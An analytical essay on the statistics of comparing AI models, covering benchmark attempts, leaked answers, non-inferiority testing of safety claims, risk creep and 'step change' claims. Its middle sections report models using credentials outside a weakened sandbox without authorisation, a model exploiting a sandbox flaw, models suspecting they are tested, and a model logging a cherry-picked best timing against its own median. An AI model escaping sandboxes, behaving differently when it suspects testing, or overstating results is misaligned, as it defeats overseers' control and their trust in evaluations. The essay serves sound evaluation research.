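Outside testers may not know that a safeguard has affected a result, and could easily mistake its effect for a lack of ability. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised, in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), for releasing Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that users could not see. The company had chosen hidden safeguards because they were quicker to deploy and caught fewer harmless requests.

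The number of attempts can also differ. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each challenge and three older models 30. This doesn't bias the average success rate, which extra attempts make more precise but don't tend to raise. However, extra attempts do tend to raise the share of challenges solved at least once. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. Scoring Cybench this way would have favoured the older models, but Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt.

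The best of several results also tends to improve with more attempts. For example, an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After the real improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them repeats of identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The speedups in the table above are also best results, so each needs the number of attempts beside it.

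### Leaked answers

A model has an unfair advantage if its training data included the answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from public projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. The original fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data, and this is more likely for a model trained later.

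OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require a particular function name that the problem description doesn't mention, and others check for features it doesn't specify. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share of faulty problems may be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

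Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on this benchmark and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems without knowing the answers, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have solved at least about 52 of the 82, even if it solved all the others. That does not prove memorisation, because OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong programmer might guess some hidden requirements. But the more lucky guesses the score would have required, the more likely it is that the model memorised answers.

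Older models had seen some answers too. For example, OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a comment from one of the original fixes word for word. Having seen answers makes a comparison unfair only to the extent that it helps one model more than the other.

Anthropic addressed the concern in advance by having a Claude model compare each attempted fix with the original and estimate the probability of memorisation. It then removed suspicious problems and recalculated the scores. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 at every possible cut-off. At the main cut-off, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three related benchmarks, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic also saw gains on private tests and concluded that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the improvement.

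This argument's weakness is that it depends on an accurate detector. *How good is Mythos?* cites a simulation by K. Matthew Dupree in which all of a new model's gains come from memorisation, but an inaccurate detector makes them look genuine. To see why with a simpler example, suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 problems, and a new model solves the same 400 plus 60 it has memorised. The detector catches a third of those 60 and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest.

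| | Problems | Old model | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 500 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 12.0 points |
| After removal | 436 | 82.6% | 91.7% | 9.2 points |

Although the whole lead comes from memorisation, it shrinks by only 2.8 points when the detector removes 12.8% of the problems, much as in Anthropic's results. Using many cut-offs, as Anthropic does, is better than using one, but it can't make up for a detector that confuses memorised fixes with original ones.

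The detector also showed signs of being unreliable. OpenAI had found much less leakage in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from a different group, than in SWE-bench Verified. But by the essay's reading of Anthropic's chart, the detector's median estimated probability of memorisation was higher for Pro (42%) than for Verified (35%). Either Mythos Preview had seen more of Pro's answers than expected, or the estimates are poor. The private tests are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, but outsiders can't check them.

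Researchers can also test memory directly. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a problem's identification number and fragments of its description, without the code. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. Running this check on both the old and new models would show whether one had a larger advantage. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes asking for a solution in several separate sessions, on the assumption that a memorised answer will stay the same while a newly reasoned one will vary. This evidence is weaker, because an easy problem with one obvious solution could also produce identical answers.

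Changing benchmarks has not solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but later withdrew the recommendation after judging 30% of its tasks broken, as quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a new version whose makers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They also stopped models from looking up answers during the test, but they could not rule out memorisation because the public fixes are older than the models. The best systems also now solve almost all the tasks.

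### Tasks that the old model failed

The choice of tasks can also make a test unfair. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task into a test, with 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, and Mythos Preview did far better. The result is good evidence of a new ability, but it is a poor guide to the average difference between the models because the test was built around something the old model could hardly do.

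The bias is worst when a developer selects tasks by their results and then reuses those results as the old model's score. Suppose that two models are equally good. Each has a 90% chance of solving any of 100 easy tasks, a 50% chance on 100 medium tasks and a 10% chance on 100 hard ones. The developer runs the old model once and keeps the tasks it fails, which will be about 10 easy, 50 medium and 90 hard ones. The old model's recorded score on these 150 tasks is zero. The new model will solve about

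10 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.1 = 43

of them, or 29%. It appears much better only because some of the old model's failures were bad luck. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the developer ran the old model again, it would also solve about 43.

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on the finished Firefox test, which avoids this error. But a second run doesn't remove the bias that arises when models have different strengths. Suppose two models each reliably solve 100 of 200 tasks, including 60 that both solve. On the 100 tasks that the old model fails, the new one scores 40% and the old one scores zero, however often the developer repeats the test. If the test were made from the new model's failures instead, the scores would be reversed. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing tasks before they see how either model performs.

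A few tasks can strongly affect the results. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful Firefox attacks relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview stayed ahead, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet 4.6 had concentrated on those two flaws, which looked promising but which it couldn't exploit.

### Models that change or disappear

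A fair test requires the old model to be available. Chan found that outside researchers could no longer run code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family that would have been a useful comparator. Developers also update models without announcing it, so the same name can refer to different models over time.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a competitor's model. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Anthropic's Terminal-Bench tests matched the published score. By April, Anthropic was struggling to reproduce that result, and it left Gemini out of the comparison that used longer time limits. Anthropic did not identify the cause, which could have been a change in the model, in the service that runs it or in Anthropic's setup.

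Published scores are an imperfect substitute because they may come from an outdated version of the earlier model. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan did not think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, and he still considered Claude 3 slightly better based on his own use.

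A developer can prevent much of this for its own models by keeping the exact version it tested, along with the harness, prompts and individual answers. When it changes the harness, it can run the old model in both the old harness and the new one, to separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the new model. Outside testers depend on the developer for access. They could also compare the new model with an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw or alter their saved copies.

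### The same conditions or the best conditions

Giving both models the same conditions prevents a tester from quietly helping one of them, but the conditions may still suit one model better. Step-by-step prompts usually improve a model's answers, but Chan points out that they often made Google's PaLM perform worse. A grading method can also suit one model better. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic began showing the grading model each tested model's reasoning as well as its answer. This hardly affected most scores, but it noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score on a test about charts.

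The alternative is to give each model the conditions in which it performs best. That is closer to what a determined attacker or a large customer would do, so it is better for estimating marginal risk. But testers can't know when they have found the best conditions. A developer may spend weeks tuning a harness for its new model and an afternoon on the old one, or it may hold the new model back by using a harness built around the old one. Testers can limit this problem by giving each model the same tuning budget and tuning on practice tasks that are not in the test.

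It is better to report both comparisons where possible. In the code-speedup test, results with the standard harness support the claim that Mythos Preview is the better model under those conditions, but they don't show that it made larger speedups possible, because Opus 4.6 had already achieved one with the experimental harness.

A developer that can carefully tune only one model should tune the old one if it claims a large advance, because poor tuning of the old model exaggerates the advance. If it claims that a release adds little risk, it should instead try hardest to bring out what the new model can do.

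## Claims that a new model is no riskier than the last

A developer that calls its new model no riskier than an earlier one usually cites similar results on a safety test. Similar results on a small test are weak evidence. Suppose two models each behave dangerously in 2 of 20 runs. The observed difference is zero, but its rough 95% interval runs from −19 to +19 percentage points, so the new model's true rate could be almost three times the old one's.

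"No significant difference" means the data are compatible with a difference of zero. To show that a new model is "no worse", the data have to rule out any increase in risk large enough to matter. A smaller test makes it easier to find no significant difference but harder to rule out such an increase.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new drug with some other advantage, such as a lower price, works about as well as the existing one. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, because every confidence interval has some width. The researchers therefore choose in advance a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. They call the new drug non-inferior if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

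A lower rate of dangerous behaviour is better, so the result depends on the upper end of the interval. These invented examples use a margin of one percentage point.

| Interval for the change in the rate (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.3 | Non-inferior, and significantly safer |
| −0.9 to +0.6 | Non-inferior, with no significant difference |
| −1.0 to +2.0 | No significant difference, but not shown to be non-inferior |
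| +0.2 to +0.8 | Significantly riskier, but still non-inferior |
| +1.2 to +3.0 | Riskier by more than the margin |

A model can be significantly riskier and still pass, so the margin matters as much as the data. In medicine, the margin has to be smaller than the old drug's benefit over a placebo, or a useless drug could pass. If earlier trials show that the old drug prevents at least 6 deaths per 100 patients, researchers might require the new one to keep half that benefit, which gives a margin of 3 deaths per 100. AI developers have no equivalent trials to base a margin for dangerous behaviour on, so they have to decide how much extra harm is acceptable, and they should do so before they see the results.

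The test also rests on two assumptions. One is that the trial has assay sensitivity, meaning that it can detect a real difference between the drugs. Careless measurement makes it harder for a company to show that its drug is better in an ordinary trial, but it can help the company in a non-inferiority trial, because it tends to hide differences and finding no difference counts as success.

The other assumption, called constancy, is that the old drug still works as well as it did in the trials that established its benefit. This assumption can fail if, for instance, bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. A new antibiotic may then match the old one and still have little effect.

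### Anthropic's sandbox figures

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That title and a similar one, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), are clearly right if the comparison is with Mythos 5. The 0.2-point difference from Opus 5.5 could at most support a claim that the new model is no worse.

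Two weeks later, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) described Anthropic's test for this behaviour in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of flawed sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never authorise the model to leave. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to prevent real harm.

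Siren separately measures whether a model reaches outside, whether it uses what is there, and whether it does so without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what was there without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The earlier figure of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 falls in neither range, so it probably reflects a different measure or version of the test. A reader comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that Mythos 5.2 became safer within two weeks.

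The number of scenarios needed to rule out an increase of m, if the models' true rates are p₁ and p₂ and these are equal, is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / m²

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_a is 1.645, and z_b is again 0.84. If both true rates are 3.2% and the margin is one percentage point,

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.032 × 0.968 / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

scenarios for each model. The 2.5% level that is more usual in medicine would require about 4,900.

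If the 3.1% and 3.3% rates come from about 1,700 scenarios per model, the test had only a 50% chance of ruling out a one-point increase. It would have narrowly ruled one out, with an upper limit of about +0.8 points, because the new model's observed rate was slightly lower. But one point is almost a third of Opus 5.5's rate. Ruling out an increase of a tenth of that rate, or 0.32 points, would take about 37,000 scenarios per model.

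These numbers are for independent scenarios. If both models faced the same scenarios and half of each model's failures were in scenarios where the other also failed, a paired comparison would need about 2,000 scenarios instead of 3,800. But scenarios that share a sandbox probably give similar results. A correlation of 0.02 within each of 26 sandboxes would make 1,700 scenarios about as informative as 740 independent ones, and without pairing the upper limit would rise to about +1.3 points. The same percentages could therefore pass or fail depending on the pairing and the correlation within sandboxes, which a headline figure leaves out.

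### Models that suspect a test

A safety test has assay sensitivity if a model that would behave dangerously in real use also does so in the test. Mythos 5's rate of 39% is encouraging because it shows that the scenarios can lead a model to misbehave, but they might still miss a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result.

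Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to this. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and another model scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

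A simple calculation shows why this matters for a close comparison. Suppose these shares also applied in the sandbox test, and a model never misused anything when it acted on a suspicion. Then dividing each observed misuse rate by the share of scenarios in which the model didn't act on a suspicion gives the misuse rate when the model isn't suspicious.

| | Observed rate | Share acting on suspicion | Rate in the other scenarios |
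|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% | 5.4% |

The order reverses if Mythos 5.2 behaved well in 96% of scenarios because it suspected a test, since the same observed rate would then imply misuse in 78% of the others. That is an extreme assumption, and the shares come from other tests. Suspicion could also increase misuse, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation may see no harm in using a password it finds there.

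Running more scenarios would reduce random error, but if suspicion lowers the rate, repeating the test would not correct for that. A more useful experiment would be to weaken the internal signals associated with test awareness, run the same scenarios again and compare the change in both models. Outside testers can also find behaviour that a developer's own tests would only suggest. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

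Strong safeguards can also hide differences between models. 杨 reported that when Anthropic combined clear instructions about the sandbox, a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action, unauthorised use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. This is good evidence that the safeguards work, at least in these scenarios. But with these safeguards, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 look almost the same, although their rates without safeguards were 25.8% and at most 1.6%. A developer therefore needs results without safeguards to compare the models, as well as results with safeguards to estimate the risk to customers.

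### Whether the old model's record still applies

An AI model can become riskier even if its parameters don't change, because its risk also depends on how it is used. If companies let agents control more of their systems than they did a year ago, the same rate of misbehaviour will cause more harm. A new model that misbehaves as often as its predecessor would then pose more risk than the developer accepted for the predecessor.

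Developers also rely on earlier models when they argue about dangers that no test has revealed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's newer models, based partly on experience with its previous ones. That experience would be a poorer guide if a model's capabilities and tendencies changed suddenly with scale, or if test awareness were more common than Anthropic believes, and the report lists both possibilities as limitations.

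Even with equal rates, the models may pose different risks because they differ in ability. O'Rahilly and Kaviani note that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox and can take more serious actions once outside. Siren deliberately makes escape easier, so it measures what a model will do more than how hard a sandbox it could break. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. If the two were equally willing to leave a sandbox, Mythos 5.2 would probably escape a well-built one more often.

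### How small increases build up

Medical statisticians use the term "biocreep" for the decline in effectiveness that can build up over a series of non-inferiority tests, even if each test is sound. Suppose that drug B is slightly worse than drug A but within the margin, and becomes the standard treatment. Drug C can then pass its test while being slightly worse than B, and after several rounds the newest drug may be no better than a placebo.

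In AI, Alaga and Chen raised the same worry in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, and the Frontier Model Forum called it risk creep. Williams and colleagues compare it to boiling a frog, because people may not notice each small increase in risk. They add that standards could collapse quickly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow at once.

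If a developer releases ten successors to a model, each 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as risky as the original. A misbehaviour rate of 3.2% would become 8.3%. With 1,700 independent scenarios per model, the developer would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the first increase. If it compared the tenth model with the original, the gap of 5.1 percentage points would be more than six standard errors and very hard to miss.

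Biocreep may be uncommon in medicine. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) reports simulated series of trials in which it was rare except when the constancy assumption failed. This finding is less reassuring for AI. Nobody tries to make each new drug slightly worse, but AI developers do try to make each generation more capable, which tends to raise the risks that depend on capability. Risks that depend on a model's behaviour can fall with better training, as unauthorised use did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

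Anthropic's overall risk ratings have risen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's view that the risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low rather than very low, and the rating was still low in November. Nobody can calculate a rate of increase from these labels, and a risk could grow considerably before its label changed.

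Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these marginal judgements "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them lead to good decisions. He gives an example of gradual change from biology, where graders estimated that reproducing the work people had done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. He agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but complains that the company did not make clear what number would have.

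### Fixed references and ceilings

A developer can stop the margins from adding up by comparing every release with the same early model. If the margin is one point and the early model's rate is 3.2%, the tenth release must stay below 4.2%, just like the first. If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, the tenth release's rate could reach 13.2%. Dividing the margin into ten steps of 0.1 points would also limit the total, but each comparison would need about 380,000 scenarios.

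The choice of reference model is difficult. If the reference is Mythos 5, a model that misused outside resources in 39% of scenarios would count as no worse. A much older model might have a low rate only because it was too incompetent to find anything outside the sandbox, and then almost any useful agent would fail the comparison. If the developer chooses the safest model so far, its measured rate is probably low partly by luck, because it is the lowest of many. The developer also has to keep the reference model running and retest it whenever the scenarios change. The Frontier Model Forum's objection that fixed historical standards can put careful companies at a disadvantage also applies here.

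An absolute ceiling doesn't need a reference model. If a developer set a limit of 5%, about 800 scenarios would be enough to show that a model with a true rate of 3.2% was below it. But someone has to justify the 5%, and a limit on misbehaviour in artificial scenarios is not a limit on harm. Anthropic warned that Siren's rates are not the probabilities of misbehaviour in real use. A ceiling also lets a developer's models get worse until they reach it, so it works best with a fixed reference.

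### The EU's reference models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer that shows a model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model has fewer duties. For example, it doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk in question. The rule applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks.

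The reference model must normally have completed the code's full risk assessment, been found acceptable, and been covered in a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which would rule out most competitors' closed models. There must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. If the model later loses its status as safe, the developer must find another reference or give up the exemption, which partly addresses the problem that an earlier finding of safety may not hold.

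The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The two models must also have no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk. Under the code, developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and should leave a wide enough safety margin to cover uncertainty.

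These conditions resemble a non-inferiority test without a numerical margin. Without the word "negligible", a developer could pass more easily by using a smaller, noisier benchmark. The rule suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Mythos 5.2 would have difficulty qualifying on cyber risk against Opus 5.5, because it found 8.3 percentage points more of the known vulnerabilities.

The code is less clear about whether minor gains can build up over successive releases. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model should stop a company from using the exemption many times in a row, but only if a model that used the exemption doesn't count as fully assessed. Otherwise, the allowance for minor gains could apply again at each release. Williams and colleagues also found it unclear whether the AI Act lets a company judge its risks relative to competitors. The code seems to allow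 this for protection against theft, if the comparison is with open models, but they could not tell whether it also allows it for safeguards on a model's behaviour.

European railways have more experience with such comparisons. The GAMAB rule compares a new transport system as a whole with the existing one, so a higher risk in one part can be acceptable if another part is safer. The 1999 edition of the railway standard EN 50126 describes this rule alongside an absolute limit. Under that limit, a technical system may add at most 1 in 100,000 to a person's annual risk of death, which is a twentieth of the death rate of children and teenagers (about 2 in 10,000 a year).

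The EU's Regulation 402/2013, which sets out a common method for assessing railway safety, also lets engineers judge a new system's safety by comparing it with an existing one. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions and operating conditions. AI developers would struggle to meet these conditions because they often replace a model before it has been in use for long and give its successor more to do.

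## What counts as a step change

A developer has to rule out a large increase in risk to call its new model no riskier than the last. To call the model a step change, the developer has to work out how much improvement earlier progress gave reason to expect, then show that the actual gain was larger.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in its system card as "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation", that is, in finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Outsiders argued about this claim for months, often misunderstanding each other because "step change" has at least four meanings.

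A step change can mean a large gain over the predecessor. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on some scale. If a developer releases nothing for a year and then releases a model that scores 14 points higher than its last one, the gain is large, but the trend alone would have predicted it.

A step change can also be a score above the trend line. A model that gains 8 points in two months, when the line rises by 2.3, is about 6 points above it. When that model comes out, nobody can tell whether the gain is a single jump or a lasting change of slope. After a single jump, later models follow a parallel line about 6 points higher, whereas after a change of slope they move further and further above the old line, and forecasts based on that line get worse with each release.

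Finally, people use the phrase for a new kind of ability, something no earlier model could do at all. This can appear without a jump in anything else. A long attack on a computer network, for example, succeeds only if every step does. For 32 independent and equally difficult steps, the chances are:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
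| 98% | 52% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 96% goes from almost never finishing the attack to finishing it more than a quarter of the time. Counting only completed attacks makes this look like a sudden change, although the success rate per step rose by just six percentage points.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

A trend line needs many models on one scale, but most benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks instead. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

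score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of tests.

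The formula also shows why easy tests barely distinguish strong models from one another. Ho and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the two would score 28% and 93%. If the difficulty were 0 instead, both would score above 99.9%, and a single wrongly marked answer could shift a score by more than the gap between them.

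Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the scores, so someone has to choose the zero point and the unit. Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. One unit in the original paper therefore equals about 24 points on the index. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points (95% interval 11 to 16).

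The index reduces each model to one number, which hides the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Several Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The number also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

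Given a trend line, a model's lead in months is

months ahead = 12 × (model's score − line's value on the release date) / (line's rise per year)

This is the time the line would take to reach the model's score.

### A slope ratio that depends on one model

Anthropic built its own version of the index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to its best models up to a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three dates, each the release date of an earlier model, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

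In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, Anthropic reported that the line through its best models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above it. Mythos Preview was therefore about 5.1 months ahead of the trend (12 × 5.8 / 13.6).

One such point is enough to produce most of the reported range. Suppose that the last model before the break is exactly on a line with slope s, and that the new model comes out a time t later and lands d points above the line. The later slope is (st + d) / t, so

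slope ratio = 1 + d / (st)

With d = 5.8 and s = 13.6, the ratio depends only on how long before the new model the break falls.

| Time from the break to the new model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months (break at Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months (break at Opus 4.5) | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The model and its lead are the same in every row. The ratio is highest when the measurement period starts just before the jump, so it can't be used to forecast how fast later models will improve. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

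Ho and colleagues had tested a similar method on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of the slope within a few months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. They therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation. In real data up to 2025, they found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after a break in April 2024, just below the ratio of 2 that they count as an acceleration. Anthropic's ratios range from below that threshold to well above it.

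The score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that the model's highest-scoring snapshot scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the 5.8-point lead is equally uncertain, Mythos Preview was about 3 to 9 months ahead, not counting error in the line. This is reasonable evidence that there was a jump on Anthropic's index, but it doesn't show well how large the jump was.

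### One company's trend or everyone's

Anthropic's line includes only its own models. The essay *How good is Mythos?* instead estimates how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the best models from all companies, and finds a much smaller lead.

| Method | Estimated ECI score | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.4 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same with some benchmarks replaced or added | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
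| Anthropic's score converted to the public scale | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

The two sets of estimates are compatible because Anthropic had been behind, so a model could be a large advance for the company without moving the field forward much. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists scores of 156 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from 5 February 2026, and 160 for an OpenAI model from 5 March. By the essay's estimates, Mythos Preview was 4 to 6 points better than its predecessor but at most 2 points better than a competitor's month-old model.

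The second estimate relies partly on SWE-bench Pro, where leaked answers may have helped the new model. Excluding that benchmark would lower the score by 0.9 points, equivalent to most of a month of progress.

The date matters just as much, since moving a model's date by a month changes its lead by a month. The essay dates other models from their public release, but it has to date Mythos Preview from its announcement on 7 April. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and counting from then would add about six weeks to the lead. If Mythos Preview had reached the public only in June, when Fable 5 did, the lead would be two months shorter.

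### Two estimates of the lead in cybersecurity

Anthropic claimed a step change in cybersecurity, and a model can be ordinary overall but exceptional in one field. Outside estimates differ far more on cybersecurity than on overall capability. *How good is Mythos?* appeared in May, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) followed in June.

| Months ahead of the cyber trend | *How good is Mythos?* | Epoch AI |
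|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 (90th percentile 4.8) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |

For Mythos Preview, the first estimate's range is entirely below the second's. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap, and there are several better explanations.

Some of the estimates are for different snapshots of Mythos Preview. Some outside testers had an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 according to Epoch AI. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than one snapshot on its 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones". In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus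 4.6.

That result shows how a new ability can make an improvement look larger than it is. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. Going from 28 steps to 32 turns a failure into a complete takeover of the network, but it is a modest gain in skill.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer snapshot then did better, completing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the snapshots were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by at least this much about 18% of the time. The newer snapshot also completed the attack in a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so it is better evidence of a real difference.

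The estimates also treat one benchmark, CyberGym, very differently. It tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on the trend, and the essay calls this its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that only the specified flaw counts. Anthropic stopped using it in July for the same reason, although in April the company had considered CyberGym one of the better measures.

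By the formula above, if a perfect model could score at most 95%, the 1.3-point difference between the two models corresponds to a capability gap of 0.12 divided by the benchmark's slope. If the maximum is 84%, it corresponds to a gap of 0.91 divided by that slope, more than seven times as large. But that close to the ceiling, a few badly written tasks could also account for the whole difference. If CyberGym is saturated, it can neither confirm nor rule out a large jump.

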